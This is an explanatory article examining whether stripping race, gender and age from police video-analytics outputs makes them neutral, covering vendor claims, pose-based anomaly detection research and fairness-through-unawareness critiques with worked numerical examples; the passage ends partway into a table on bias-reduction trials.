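# Does removing race, gender and age from police video analytics remove discrimination?

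## How police video analytics works and where an attribute can be removed

Police video analytics is software that processes camera footage so that officers can search it or act on it. The software picks out people, vehicles and objects, labels them and follows them from frame to frame. Some products also send a message, called an alert, when a listed event seems to be under way, such as a stolen car passing, somebody climbing a fence or two people starting to fight. In American cities the software often runs in a real-time crime center, a room where officers monitor street cameras, gunshot sensors and plate readers (cameras that read number plates and compare them with a list of wanted vehicles) on one set of screens.

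Discrimination law restricts unequal treatment on grounds such as race, gender and age, which lawyers call protected attributes. Some vendors, police agencies and researchers argue that software that never reports a protected attribute cannot discriminate by it, so its alerts give policing a neutral baseline. Their opponents think a system can burden one group even if it never identifies that group. Lawyers distinguish disparate treatment, which is treating people differently because of a protected attribute, from disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral-looking rule burdens one group more without adequate justification.

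It is hard to say how many police forces use such software. The *Atlas of Surveillance*, a public database from the American digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), held more than 15,000 entries from over 6,000 jurisdictions in August 2026, but it also counts drones, body cameras and gunshot sensors. Figures for individual companies are firmer. Flock Safety, best known for its plate readers, has about 120,000 cameras across the United States, according to TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that thousands of agencies in 49 states can search the company's data. Axon sells Fusus, a system that combines camera feeds into one view for police and had more than 200,000 cameras according to an older count cited by EFF.

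Alerts about behaviour are less common than these numbers suggest. Ferguson's *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision* (2025), a law-review article on real-time crime centers, reports that many police systems do not yet use alerts for unusual activity, because a whole city is hard to predict. Ferguson also found no federal, state or local statute on the use of these centers, so departments mostly write their own rules.

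### From the camera to the police car

Suppose a camera hangs over the street outside a bar, and late one Friday two young men start shoving each other under it.

The process starts before any software runs, when someone decides where to put the cameras. Chicago has linked more than 32,000 cameras, according to Ferguson, while other cities cover only the downtown or the areas that police class as high-crime. A scuffle outside the cameras' view cannot produce an alert, however good the software is.

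Next the software finds the people. A detector draws a box around every shape it classes as a person in each frame, and a tracker links the boxes over time so that each person keeps the same label. Following someone from one camera to the next is harder. *The Dawn of Robot Surveillance* (Stanley, 2019), a report for the American Civil Liberties Union, described how cluttered backgrounds, changing light and blocked views prevented computers of the time from doing a task that a human guard finds easy. Some newer cameras help with tracking. Flock's Condor video camera has a mode that automatically zooms in on people and vehicles, according to Jalopnik's *Surprise, Surprise* (2026).

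At this point the software still has only pixels. One minute of video at the low resolution of 640 by 480 contains about half a billion of them, by Stanley's calculation. A neural network reduces each short clip to a much smaller list of numbers, which engineers call features. Nobody assigns a meaning to each number. Training adjusts the network until clips that share a label get similar lists. Ferguson describes recognition, in terms he calls oversimplified, as a search through stored and labelled images. A trained network keeps only the numerical settings that training produced, not the images. This difference matters for removing attributes because no entry in the feature list is labelled "skin colour", so an engineer cannot simply delete it. If the information is there, it may be spread over hundreds of numbers that also encode the person's shirt and the street lighting.

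The software computes a score from the features, say 0.83 for "fight", and sends an alert only when the score passes a threshold set by the vendor or the police department. *A Survey on Video Anomaly Detection via Deep Learning* (Alinezhad Noghre, Danesh Pazho and Tabkhi, 2025) describes the trade-off between a sensitive setting, which catches nearly every real event but also raises many false alarms, and a strict one, which gives operators fewer false alarms but misses some real events. Some products let users adjust the setting. EFF obtained the manual for Avigilon, a camera system from Motorola Solutions, which has a scale from 1 to 10 for detecting camera tampering. The manual recommends a lower setting where moving shadows trigger false alerts.

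The operator now reads an alert such as "possible fight, camera 214, 23:41". This is an attribute-free output, meaning that it does not state anyone's race, gender or age. But when the operator opens the video, they see the two men's apparent race, sex and age. The operator judges whether the shoving is serious, then either closes the alert or sends a car and tells the officers what to expect. The officers may question the men, arrest one of them, or find that everyone has left.

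The alert, the operator's decision and anything the officers wrote down then become part of the record. A department may later read those entries as evidence that the corner needs more attention, and a vendor may use them to adjust the product. TechRadar reports that Flock already does something similar with searches, letting officers rate the results and using the ratings to refine what the tool returns.

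### Fixed rules, trained detectors, anomalies and free text

Unlike the fight detector outside the bar, some systems that police buy do not learn about behaviour. A speed camera compares a number with a limit. A plate reader turns the image of a plate into characters and looks them up in a list. Much of what is called anomaly detection in parks and parking lots is equally simple. Ferguson explains that it just detects movement where nobody expects any. When a system uses a fixed rule, whoever wrote the rule or filled the list makes the judgement. EFF reviewed hundreds of policy documents on plate readers and found that agencies very rarely describe how someone gets onto a watchlist.

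An event detector is trained on clips that people have marked "fight" or "no fight", "gun" or "no gun", and it learns to reproduce those marks. What it detects as a fight therefore depends on the annotators' judgement and on whatever else the marked clips happened to have in common. Behaviour is harder to label than objects. Ferguson gives the example of a bear hug that resembles an assault, and notes that software might mistake a game of tackle football for a brawl or a stickball bat for a weapon.

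Video anomaly detection does not use a list of bad events. In a common design, the model sees only ordinary footage and learns to reconstruct it or to predict the next frames. When it later makes an unusually large error, the system treats the scene as abnormal. Avigilon's version needs two weeks to learn the normal motion of a scene and one week to learn the normal activity of cars and people, according to the manual that EFF published. What counts as normal depends on the setting. Alinezhad Noghre and colleagues point out that cycling is normal on a road but abnormal on a pedestrian walkway, that a punch means something different in a boxing gym, and that a model trained in one setting often fails in another. Such a model measures only how rare something is, and a wheelchair may be as rare on a given street as a robbery.

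With the newest products, an officer can describe what to look for in ordinary language instead of choosing from a menu. These products use vision-language models, which accept images and text together and answer in text. Flock Safety's *Flock FreeForm* offers natural-language search across video and plate data, with real-time alerts. Wired reporters who reconstructed part of Flock's interface also found a watch list that monitors an area until somebody who fits a description, such as a person in scrubs, appears. Flock is testing another tool with a few police partners. The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people* (2026) reports that 14 of the tool's ready-made prompts need no plate, name or physical description, only a place, a period and a pattern, such as vehicles that visited three or more shops in three days.

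It is less clear how consistently such models judge a scene. Ferguson cites an experiment in which researchers showed doorbell-camera footage to GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet, and asked whether a crime was happening and whether to call the police. The answers varied by model. All three models are long out of date, and newer ones may disagree less.

### Counting the mistakes

Arguments about bias in these systems rely on a few error measures, which are easiest to understand as counts. In an invented example, a department reviews 10,000 clips from cameras like the one outside the bar and finds 100 real fights.

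| | Fight | No fight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 80 | 198 | 278 |
| No alert | 20 | 9,702 | 9,722 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The true positive rate is the share of real fights that the detector catches, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of fight-free scenes that it flags anyway, here 198 of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, here 80 of 278, or about 29%. Using the same table, a vendor can correctly advertise a false positive rate of 2% while an officer correctly complains that seven alerts in ten are wrong. This happens because fights are so rare that 2% of the fight-free scenes produces more alerts than the real fights do.

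Lowering the threshold changes the true positive rate, the false positive rate and precision. If the detector now catches 95 fights but flags 990 quiet scenes, precision drops to about 9%. Precision also depends on how common fights are. On a calmer street, with 10 fights in 10,000 clips, the original detector would send about 8 correct alerts and 200 wrong ones at the same true and false positive rates. Two neighbourhoods can therefore have identical rates but very different precision. Comparing any of these figures by race requires a record of race, which attribute-free software does not create.

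### Input, features, output

An engineer can remove a protected attribute from such a system at three points, with quite different results.

An attribute can be removed from the input. Pose-based analysis replaces each person with a moving stick figure of body joints before any scoring, which removes skin colour and clothing. Alinezhad Noghre and colleagues warn that this abstraction will also make it harder for a system to detect that someone is carrying a weapon. The stick figure still shows gait and bodily proportions, and the system still has the camera's location and the time of day. Any of these can be a proxy, which is information that correlates with a protected attribute and can stand in for it.

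Engineers can also leave the footage unchanged and try to remove the attribute from the features, the list of numbers a network computes from the footage. A standard method trains a second network to predict an attribute, such as gender, from the features, and penalises the first network whenever the prediction is right. Over many rounds of training, the features should contain less and less information about gender. This normally requires training images labelled by gender or race, so a company that refuses on principle to collect such labels will have difficulty removing the attribute or checking that it has been removed.

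The third and last place to remove an attribute is the output, which is by far the easiest to change. The developer deletes "race" from the list of things that the product reports or lets users search for. Nothing earlier in the system has to change, so the same pixels give the same features and scores, and the bar camera sends the same alerts as before. The neutrality claim is only about this third kind of removal. A vendor of pose-based software may be able to promise more, but that promise depends on what data the software receives, and the wording of its alerts doesn't strengthen it.

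Track, a video search tool from the company Veritone, does not currently let users search by skin colour, but its algorithm uses skin tone, among other attributes, to tell people apart, a Veritone spokesperson told MIT Technology Review (*How a new type of AI is helping police skirt facial recognition*, 2025). The tool finds people in recorded video by body size, gender, hair, clothing and accessories, and it had 400 customers, including police departments and universities, at the time of the article. The Marshall Project (2025) reported that the algorithm can't be used to track by skin colour, but the spokesperson described only a limit on what users can search for. When Track follows a man through a crowd, skin tone may therefore help determine which man it follows.

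Vendors are right that a camera system does not automatically include ethnicity detection. *Uyghur Surveillance & Ethnicity Detection Analytics in China*, Healy's (2021) expert report for the Uyghur Tribunal, describes it as a separate product that needs its own hand-picked set of thousands of faces and probably thousands of hours of labour. Software without a race label usually has no hidden race classifier, but only tests on the software can show whether its features still carry racial information.

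### Products that did report race

Some software, by contrast, is built to identify ethnicity. Healy, who works for the surveillance-research firm IPVM, found that a 2017 Chinese national standard called for face-recognition systems to detect "ethnicity" and "skin color", and that public tenders routinely specified a Uyghur or Han label. Dahua, the world's second-largest maker of surveillance equipment, advertised "real-time Uyghur warnings" in its policing software. Ethnicity itself triggers these warnings, so a person the software labels as Uyghur can set one off just by walking past a camera.

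Removing an attribute from the output is the simplest kind of removal, but even that is hard for an outsider to confirm. Hikvision, Dahua's larger rival, marketed a camera that reported sex, ethnicity and skin colour with a stated accuracy of at least 90%, and deleted the web page when IPVM asked about it in 2019. IPVM's *Hikvision Admits Minority Recognition, Now Claims Canceled* reports that the company later told a Danish newspaper it had removed its minority-recognition function through a firmware update, but offered no proof. In December 2022, a county on Hainan Island awarded a $6 million contract in which Uyghur detection was part of a Hikvision product's standard configuration, according to The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* (2023).

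IBM developed a video search tool with footage from New York police cameras. By 2012 it was testing searches by age, gender, hair colour, facial hair and skin tone, a joint investigation by Type Investigations (2018) and The Intercept found. The police department said that a handful of counterterrorism officials had the tool for evaluation only and had been told not to try the skin-tone search. It later rejected a version that could search by ethnicity. Its spokesman said there was nothing improper in looking for a suspect who matched a victim's description, but the department wanted to avoid even the appearance of "technological racial profiling". Rick Kjeldsen, a former IBM researcher on the project, called this account misleading and said IBM would not have explored the feature if the police had said they did not want it.

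IBM later sold the capability elsewhere. Its 2017 release let users filter people in body-camera footage by tags such as "Asian", "Black" and "White". Campus police at California State University, Northridge, confirmed that they had used the software's filters, including skin tone, and credited such searches with helping to find two suspects in a sexual assault case. IBM had withdrawn its video analytics product by July 2019, according to Type Investigations (2019).

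The products that American police use now mostly leave out race, but they are less likely to leave out gender and age. BriefCam, a common search tool in crime centers, sorts people into "man", "woman" and "child", according to its manual, and Track offers gender as a search term. Free-text search makes attributes harder to exclude because users choose their own words. Flock denies that anyone can search for race, ethnicity or religion, and the interface that Wired reconstructed in 2026 does block some such terms. But the police search records that 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* examined that July sometimes included the target's race, and one query that Jalopnik reproduces begins "white woman wearing grey shirt, blonde hair". The blocks may be newer than those searches, or they may not catch everything. A complete filter would be difficult to write because "white",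 "black" and "brown" are also the colours of shirts and cars.

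## The case that outputs without race, gender and age are neutral

The neutrality claim rests on the idea that a decision is fair if nobody explicitly uses a protected attribute to make it. Computer scientists call this idea fairness through unawareness. Vendors and police rarely state every step, but their statements together make an argument with three premises and a conclusion.

1. The software reports nobody's race, gender or age, so officers cannot search for these attributes or cite them from an alert as a reason to act.
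2. The software applies one rule to everyone on camera.
3. Officers who respond to alerts have fewer personal choices to make about whom to stop or watch.
4. Any difference that remains between groups therefore reflects what people did.

### Who makes the argument

Flock Safety's *Are Flock Products Discriminatory?* (2026) gives the fullest version of this argument. The company says its products are not discriminatory because its plate readers do not recognise faces or collect demographic information, and raise an alert only for a vehicle associated with a reported crime. Flock contrasts this with the long-standing police practice of acting on witness descriptions. If a witness saw a white Ford, officers would stop every white Ford in the area, whereas a plate number lets them stop one car. Flock says broad stops based on descriptions have historically fallen hardest on communities of color.

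This is a serious argument, but little of it depends on leaving out race. Officers stop fewer innocent drivers because a plate number is far more specific than "white Ford". That benefit depends on somebody having noted the plate, the camera reading it correctly and the watchlist being accurate. Flock's customers can also still search by description, and a search for "white Ford" would presumably return a list of white Fords. The cameras record make, model and colour, and Flock Safety's *Understanding Flock's Testing and Development Program* gives "blue car spray-painted with yellow graffiti" as an example of a vehicle search.

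The Oakland branch of the NAACP, the American civil-rights organisation, endorsed the cameras. In a letter that Flock Safety quotes, the branch's president, Cynthia Adams, credits them with "removing the subjective judgment that too often leads to disproportionate stops" of Black and Brown residents. Her endorsement is more persuasive than the vendor's own word, but the figures published with it are about crime. Flock Safety (2025) reports that the Oakland cameras helped with 98 arrests and 89 cleared cases between August 2024 and February 2025. The company does not give figures for stops by race before and after the cameras arrived, which would be needed to test Adams's claim.

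Police pass the claim on to the public. The city website of Bloomington, Illinois, uses wording from Flock Safety that calls the cameras' data "unbiased and objective" and the technology "purpose-built to remove human bias from crime-fighting". In the same text, Flock promises never to include footage of pedestrians. The company now also sells video cameras that let officers search for people by description, though it says that plate readers never allow this. Any case for plate readers therefore does not apply to everything Flock sells.

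Kayser-Bril, in *Unchecked use of computer vision by police carries high risks of discrimination*, counted at least 11 local police forces in Europe that analyse surveillance footage automatically, and asked vendors and cities how they prevented discrimination. A BriefCam spokesperson replied that the company's software could not discriminate because it did not use skin tone as a variable. Etterbek, a Brussels municipality whose police use software to spot illegal dumping, said that its system took no account of skin tone or any other individual trait. Fraunhofer IOSB, the German research institute behind the system in Mannheim, said that its software could not be discriminatory because it models body shapes in three dimensions and analyses movements, not images.

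BriefCam's reply applies to race at most, because its product sorts people into men, women and children. The company also said it trained its software on "multi-gender, multi-age and multi-race samples" but declined to provide evidence. Fraunhofer's reply is stronger because it concerns what the software analyses, not just what it reports. None of the vendors or cities that Kayser-Bril contacted had audited whether their system produced the same output for all citizens.

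Hamburg later tested the Fraunhofer software on a public square, where it looked for hitting, kicking, pushing and gathering onlookers. According to Euro Security's *Polizeiarbeit der Zukunft*, the system does not determine age, gender or ethnicity, and staff at the local police station decide whether an alert shows a real danger. AlgorithmWatch's *AI-powered surveillance* reports that Markus Müller of the Fraunhofer Society would like police to see people in public spaces as stick figures. This would hide skin and faces from the operator as well as from the scoring model.

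Actuate, an American company that sells weapon detection for security cameras, describes its approach as "Detects Objects and Actions, Not Individuals". Its *Addressing AI Bias* argues that sending staff only alerts avoids the bias that can come from watching raw video. This is a reasonable point about discretion, because a guard with a wall of screens has to choose whom to follow and may choose by appearance. But Actuate also warns that people can act selectively on an unbiased system's alerts. It says that it tests its software across skin tones, but gives no results. Such tests would be unnecessary if leaving individuals out of the analysis were enough to prevent bias.

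### How software scores a stick figure

Research on pose-based analysis gives the most detailed reason to expect neutral scores. Suppose the camera outside the bar sends its footage to such a system. A pose estimator, itself a neural network, finds each man's shoulders, elbows, hips, knees and other joints in every frame, and the scoring model receives only their coordinates. With a common 18-point skeleton, 24 frames of one man's movement become 864 numbers, two coordinates per joint per frame. At 640 by 480, the same frames contain more than seven million pixels.

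Hirschorn and Avidan (2022), in *Normalizing Flows for Human Pose Anomaly Detection*, rescale each short sequence so that the man's position in the picture and his apparent size no longer matter. Their model learns from footage of ordinary behaviour a reversible function, *f*, that carries common movements towards the middle of a bell curve. For a new movement, *x*, it calculates a probability density, a measure of how common such movements are:

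$$\log p_X(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det\frac{df}{dx}\right|$$

The first term on the right increases as the movement lands closer to the middle of the curve. The second corrects for how much the function stretches or squeezes the space around that movement. Walking should get a high value and a violent shove a low one. Each frame gets the score of the person whose movement is least probable.

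Other teams score the same kind of data differently. *Contracting Skeletal Kinematics for Human-Related Video Anomaly Detection* (Flaborea, D'Amely di Melendugno and colleagues, 2023) turns each 12-frame sequence into a point and trains a model, COSKAD, to pull the points for ordinary movements towards a common centre. The anomaly score is the distance from that centre. *STEP* (Micorek, Koziński and Possegger, 2026) compresses 12 frames of movement into 48 numbers, the most important of which corresponds to walking across the view. It then trains a network to give common combinations of these numbers a low score and rare ones a high score.

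Researchers usually judge these models by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal frame is scored as more abnormal than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing gives 50%. On UBnormal, a benchmark of computer-generated scenes, Micorek and colleagues reached 90.1%, while the previous record for a skeleton model was 77.9%. But they say a model that doesn't use the picture itself has difficulty detecting an illegal exchange of goods or an abandoned bag if everyone's posture looks normal.

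Leaving out appearance removes a source of bias, because a skeleton model receives no information about skin colour. Hirschorn and Avidan cite research in which reconstruction errors differed between groups. Many full-image detectors use these errors as their anomaly score, so they could treat someone as abnormal only because their training footage contained few people who looked like that person.

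### What the pose researchers measured

Two more papers come from the University of North Carolina at Charlotte. *Understanding Ethics, Privacy, and Regulations in Smart Video Surveillance for Public Safety* (Rahimi Ardabili, Danesh Pazho and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete surveillance system designed around poses. *Understanding the Challenges and Opportunities of Pose-based Anomaly Detection* (Alinezhad Noghre, Danesh Pazho and colleagues, 2023) compares two pose models on two sets of footage. All five teams present fairness as an advantage of skeletons, but their main experiments don't measure it.

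| Source | Statement about fairness | What the team measured |
|---|---|---|
| Rahimi Ardabili and colleagues | "our system is racial, age, and gender neutral" | Accuracy of detection, tracking and poses; tracking speed; AUC |
| Hirschorn and Avidan | "enforcing fair decisions based only on the actions of the subject" | AUC, location of anomalies, robustness to mislabelled training data |
| Flaborea and colleagues | The model "cannot exploit biases related to skin color, gender, or clothing style" | AUC on three benchmarks |
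| Alinezhad Noghre and colleagues | Pose methods "tend to remove biases such as gender, race, and age" | AUC and two other accuracy measures on two datasets |
| Micorek and colleagues | Appearance-based models remain "vulnerable to demographic bias" | AUC and speed |

None of these papers reports results by race, gender or age in its main text, and their citations don't lead to a measurement either. Alinezhad Noghre and colleagues support their statement with a single reference, the 2022 Charlotte paper, which shares three authors with theirs. In that paper, Rahimi Ardabili and colleagues infer neutrality from the fact that their system uses neither face recognition nor personally identifiable information, and call it "a fundamental baseline to remove biases" in policing. But this is an argument about privacy, and a system that cannot identify people can still flag one group more often than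 another.

Part of the Charlotte system uses more than skeletons. To recognise a person on a second camera, it compares features computed from the image inside the box around them. The team acknowledges that someone with those features and the network's settings could in theory recover a recognisable picture, so the system sensibly replaces the settings every 30 minutes to protect privacy. But if a picture could be recovered, the features must contain a good deal of information about appearance, even though the designers call the system neutral.

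Fairness tests are lacking partly because of how researchers evaluate pose models. They almost universally use frame-level measures such as AUC, according to *From Frames to Events* (2026). A single AUC covers everyone in the footage, so it can hide differences between groups. Researchers can measure these differences, however. *Privacy Beyond Pixels* (2025), which presents a method for removing private information from the features of video models, compares results by perceived gender. In a test that used hair-brushing as a gendered cue, the original model's performance differed by 9.42% between the two groups. The method cut that gap by 42.3%, leaving more than half of it. The model did not use skeletons, so this result is weak evidence of how large the gap would be in one that did.

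Appearance can still affect a skeleton model through the pose estimator. Hirschorn and Avidan's scoring network has only about 1,000 adjustable numbers, while the estimator and tracker that supply its data have 83 million and work from ordinary images. Hirschorn and Avidan warn that a badly extracted pose may itself look like an anomaly. Alinezhad Noghre and colleagues say that clothing, lighting, camera angle and blocked views all affect the extraction. If an estimator extracts poses less accurately from people in long robes, for example, those people could get unusual scores for ordinary walking.

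Micorek and colleagues reduce false alarms from poor pose extraction by multiplying each person's anomaly score by the pose estimator's confidence, so the same unusual movement scores lower when that confidence is lower. Poor extraction for a group could therefore lead to too many alerts about its members in one system and too few in another.

Even a perfect skeleton would only partly support the conclusion that differences reflect conduct. The 2026 model raised the score of a pedestrian who turned and walked backwards, because it had learned that people normally walk forwards. The pedestrian's conduct caused the score but was harmless. Performance also varies by location. When Alinezhad Noghre and colleagues trained and tested the normalizing-flow model on staged and ordinary behaviour in a parking lot, its AUC was 60.6%, compared with 85.9% on a university campus.

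### What an attribute-free output guarantees

Leaving race, gender and age out of the output removes demographic filters from officers' searches and demographic wording from alerts. Removing the filters matters most at scale. Without a tag such as "Black" in IBM's 2017 software, somebody who wants a list of Black people has to pick them out by eye, which limits how many people a prejudiced search can reach. Without demographic wording, an alert for a possible fight gives a dispatcher no race to repeat over the radio, and an officer can't justify a stop by saying that the software reported a Black man.

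404 Media found Flock searches by race, which show how free-text search weakens this protection. Users don't need to get around the rules to search by gender, since Flock Safety's own example of a search for a person is "man wearing a cowboy hat".

Removing race, gender and age from the outputs can keep them out of an alert's text, but the claim of neutrality also covers whom the alerts are about. The invented fight detector described earlier wrongly flagged 198 of 9,900 fight-free clips. Suppose half of the 9,900 clips show one group of people and half show another. One version of the detector wrongly flags 99 clips from each group, while a second wrongly flags 66 from one group and 132 from the other. Both versions send the alert "possible fight" and have an overall false positive rate of 2%. Neither the alert text nor the advertised accuracy would reveal that the second version raises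 twice as many false alarms about one group as about the other.

### What the wider claim depends on

For attribute-free alerts to produce neutral results, several further things have to be true:

- The scores do not respond to race, gender or age through proxies such as clothing, gait or the quality of the extracted skeleton.
- The people who labelled the training clips judged the same behaviour alike, whoever was on screen.
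- The software makes mistakes at similar rates for different groups.
- The choice of events and camera locations does not single out one group's harmless habits or neighbourhoods.
- Alerts replace officers' own choices about whom to stop, and do not merely add new stops to the old ones.
- Operators and officers respond to the same alert in the same way, whoever appears in the video.

These conditions do not matter equally for every product. A plate reader that looks only for stolen cars needs no labelled examples of suspicious behaviour, so the second condition hardly applies. Its neutrality depends more on who compiles the list, where the cameras are and what officers do after a match. A fight detector has to meet all six, and its vendor cannot show that it meets any of them by pointing out that the alerts never mention race.

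## The case that leaving attributes out does not remove discrimination

Researchers who study fairness in machine learning widely consider fairness through unawareness naive, according to Xiang (2022). They developed their objection mostly in work on loans, advertising and hiring. In these areas, software can treat groups differently without any record of who belongs to which group, because other facts about a person, such as an address, correlate with group membership.

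### How researchers came to reject blindness

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, give the idea an exact form. They split what a decision-maker knows about a person, $x$, into protected traits, $x_p$, and everything else, $x_u$. A decision rule, $d$, is unaware if

$$d(x) = d(x') \quad \text{whenever} \quad x_u = x'_u$$

The definition requires that two people who differ only in race, gender or age get the same decision. An alert that omits these attributes does not guarantee even this, because a detector that works from full images could still score the same shove differently for two men of different races. Pose-based analysis comes closer to meeting the definition.

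Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008) made an early version of the objection in *Discrimination-aware data mining*. They studied rules that software extracts from databases to decide matters such as credit, and showed that removing all discriminatory attributes is "not enough when other background knowledge is available". Suppose a bank's software learns to refuse loans in one postcode. The rule does not mention race, but anyone who knows that most residents of that postcode are Black can work out whom it excludes. This is redlining, the old practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods because of who lived there. Pedreschi and colleagues formally described how rules that look safe can become discriminatory when combined with background facts, and tested their approach on German credit records.

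Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) named this problem "redundant encoding" in *Fairness Through Awareness*, meaning that the same information is also present in another form. They point out that deleting the fields for sex and sexual interest from a man's Facebook profile almost surely does not hide that he is gay, because an earlier study found that this could be predicted from his male friends' stated preferences. They add that such an encoding can have a discriminatory effect even if nobody knows it exists. A vendor may therefore sincerely but wrongly believe that its software has no access to race.

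Their alternative begins with a public measure of how similar two people are for the task at hand. If $d(x,y)$ is the distance between two people and $M(x)$ is the set of probabilities with which the system gives person $x$ each possible outcome, a fair system must satisfy

$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x,y)$$

where $D$ measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. For a fight detector, two equally violent shoves would have a distance of zero and would need exactly the same chance of an alert, whoever did the shoving. Somebody still has to decide which shoves are equally violent. Dwork and colleagues admit that justifying such a measure is one of the hardest parts of their proposal, and suggest that a regulator or a civil-rights organisation might supply it.

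Barocas and Selbst applied the objection to American law in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016). They also argue that, separately from the problem of proxies, software can inherit the prejudices of earlier decision-makers through the records it learns from.

The U.S. Department of Housing and Urban Development nevertheless proposed to protect housing algorithms from disparate impact claims if they used no protected variables or close proxies. Xiang reports that the department removed the language on algorithms from the final rule.

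### One rule, two alert rates

The central argument needs only one line of mathematics. Let $x$ stand for everything the software takes from a clip, $f(x)$ for the chance that it then sends an alert, and $P(x \mid a)$ for the share of group $a$'s clips that have those features. The group's alert rate is

$$P(\text{alert} \mid a) = \sum_x f(x)\,P(x \mid a)$$

The rule $f$ is the same for everyone and does not use $a$. Group membership affects the results only through how often the members' clips show each feature.

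This is enough to produce the detector described earlier, which wrongly flagged 66 fight-free clips of one group and 132 of another. Each group appears in 4,950 fight-free clips. Suppose the software mistakes one bear hug in three for a fight, whichever group is hugging, and raises no other false alarms. If 4% of the first group's clips show a bear hug, that makes 198 hugs and 66 false alerts. If the second group greets friends this way twice as often, that makes 396 hugs and 132 false alerts.

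Subtracting one group's rate from the other's gives the condition for equal treatment in this sense:

$$P(\text{alert} \mid a) - P(\text{alert} \mid b) = \sum_x f(x)\,\bigl[P(x \mid a) - P(x \mid b)\bigr]$$

The gap between the two groups disappears if they show every feature equally often, or if the detector reacts identically to all the features on which they differ. Otherwise it disappears only if the differences happen to cancel out. A vendor cannot know which case applies without looking at footage of both groups.

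Features can produce unequal false alerts even when they reveal little about a person's group. In the example, hugs double one group's false alerts, yet someone guessing a person's group from whether they hugged would be right only 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The difference in alerts between groups could therefore be large even if a test showed that software can hardly predict race from its features.

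Removing proxies for these attributes as well could remove information the system needs. Caton and Haas (2020), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, list postcodes as a possible proxy for race, and occupation and working hours for gender. But Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that nearly every commonly used variable correlates at least partly with some protected trait, and that some of these variables are legitimate grounds for a decision. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, sees no obvious point at which a correlation becomes worrying, and no self-evident way to tell when a feature is relevant enough to keep anyway. For example, fast arm movements may correlate with age and gender, but a fight detector that ignored them would be useless.

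### Why an unequal rate may be justified

The formula also applies to a perfect detector, one that flags every fight and nothing else. If men fight outside the bar more often than women, the detector sends more alerts about men. To equalize the alert rates, it would have to miss some men's fights or flag women who were not fighting. Unequal alert rates alone therefore do not prove discrimination.

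Overall rates can be misleading when comparing groups. In the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted a smaller share of women than of men overall. Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, explains that women had applied to more competitive departments, and that once researchers adjusted for this, women's chances were slightly better than men's. Police data could mislead in the same way. If one group spends more of its time on streets with many fights, its overall alert rate will be higher even if the detector treats both groups alike on every street.

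However, Kilbertus does not treat the adjustment as conclusive. Women may have avoided some departments because those departments were hostile to them. Similarly, an analyst who compares alerts only within each street takes the placement of cameras as given, when people may be objecting to that placement.

Even unequal false positive rates can arise without discrimination. Suppose a detector's scores are accurate for both groups, so that 60% of the clips it scores at 0.6 show fights. All other clips score zero and show none. The department sends an alert for any score above 0.5. Out of 100 clips of each group, 10 from the first group and 40 from the second score 0.6. The detector wrongly flags 4 of the first group's 94 fight-free clips, or about 4%, and 16 of the second group's 76, or about 21%. Precision is 60% for both. The false positive rates differ because more of the second group's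 clips are hard to classify. Corbett-Davies and Goel use this effect to argue against treating equal error rates as a definition of fairness.

Their argument is correct when the scores are accurate, but that condition is hard to meet. In the bear-hug example, the detector misclassifies a harmless habit as violence, which harms the group that has the habit. To distinguish accurate scores from this kind of error, an investigator would have to compare similar behaviour across groups, using a record of what really happened that neither the software nor the police had distorted.

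### How blindness can make a score less fair

Unlike in the cases so far, leaving out an attribute can itself cause harm when the same feature indicates different things in different groups.

Corbett-Davies and Goel illustrate this with COMPAS, a score that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The score does not use gender. In Broward County, Florida, fewer than 50% of women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men with the same score. Across the whole range, women reoffended about as often as men who scored about two points lower. A judge who detained everyone above a fixed score would therefore detain some women while releasing men who were more likely to reoffend.

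This happens because a blind score averages over the groups:

$$P(\text{reoffends} \mid x) = \sum_a P(\text{reoffends} \mid x, a)\,P(a \mid x)$$

Suppose, hypothetically, that 80% of the defendants with a particular record are men, and that 60% of the men and 45% of the women reoffend. An estimate that ignores gender would be 57% for everyone. That is 3 percentage points too low for the men and 12 too high for the women, because most of the defendants are men and the average is therefore closer to their rate.

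Wisconsin responded by using separate risk tools for men and women, and its Supreme Court upheld the practice in 2016, reasoning that it made the scores more accurate. Corbett-Davies and Goel also report that some judges elsewhere mentally discount women's scores. Medicine has a similar dispute. In an expanded version of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues cite researchers who argue that including race, though controversial, makes estimates of diabetes risk more precise and more equitable. Corbett-Davies and his colleagues conclude that designers should weigh a system's consequences directly, because formal fairness rules can harm the people they are meant to protect.

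The same problem could arise in video analytics, although COMPAS itself does not analyse video. An alert for drunkenness might rely on an unsteady walk. A 20-year-old who sways at two in the morning is probably drunk, while an 80-year-old who does so may have a bad hip. A stick-figure model with no information about age might score the two alike. A full-image model could infer age from the picture and learn to score them differently, even if it never reports anyone's age. Removing an attribute can therefore remove a useful correction along with a source of bias.

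None of this makes a good case for giving a fight detector race as an input. The argument for using a protected trait depends on accurate records of the outcome, and Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves warn that police arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same minor offences. A model trained on those arrests could learn to reproduce police arrest patterns. It is safer to use race only in testing, where a tester can compare the alerts for each group while the detector and the officers receive no race label.

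### Four trials of dropping the attribute

These arguments do not show how much difference dropping an attribute makes in practice. Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021) tested this on four problems in *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods*. They included the method despite its poor reputation because policymakers, managers and students they worked with kept proposing it.

In each case a model ranked people, buildings or school projects by need, and an organisation could help or inspect only those at the top of the list. The researchers compared true positive rates, meaning the share of real cases in each group that made the list. Models built only for accuracy had gaps of 30% to 100% between groups. The researchers then removed the protected attribute from the data and retrained the models.

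| Setting | What the model predicted | Attribute removed | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
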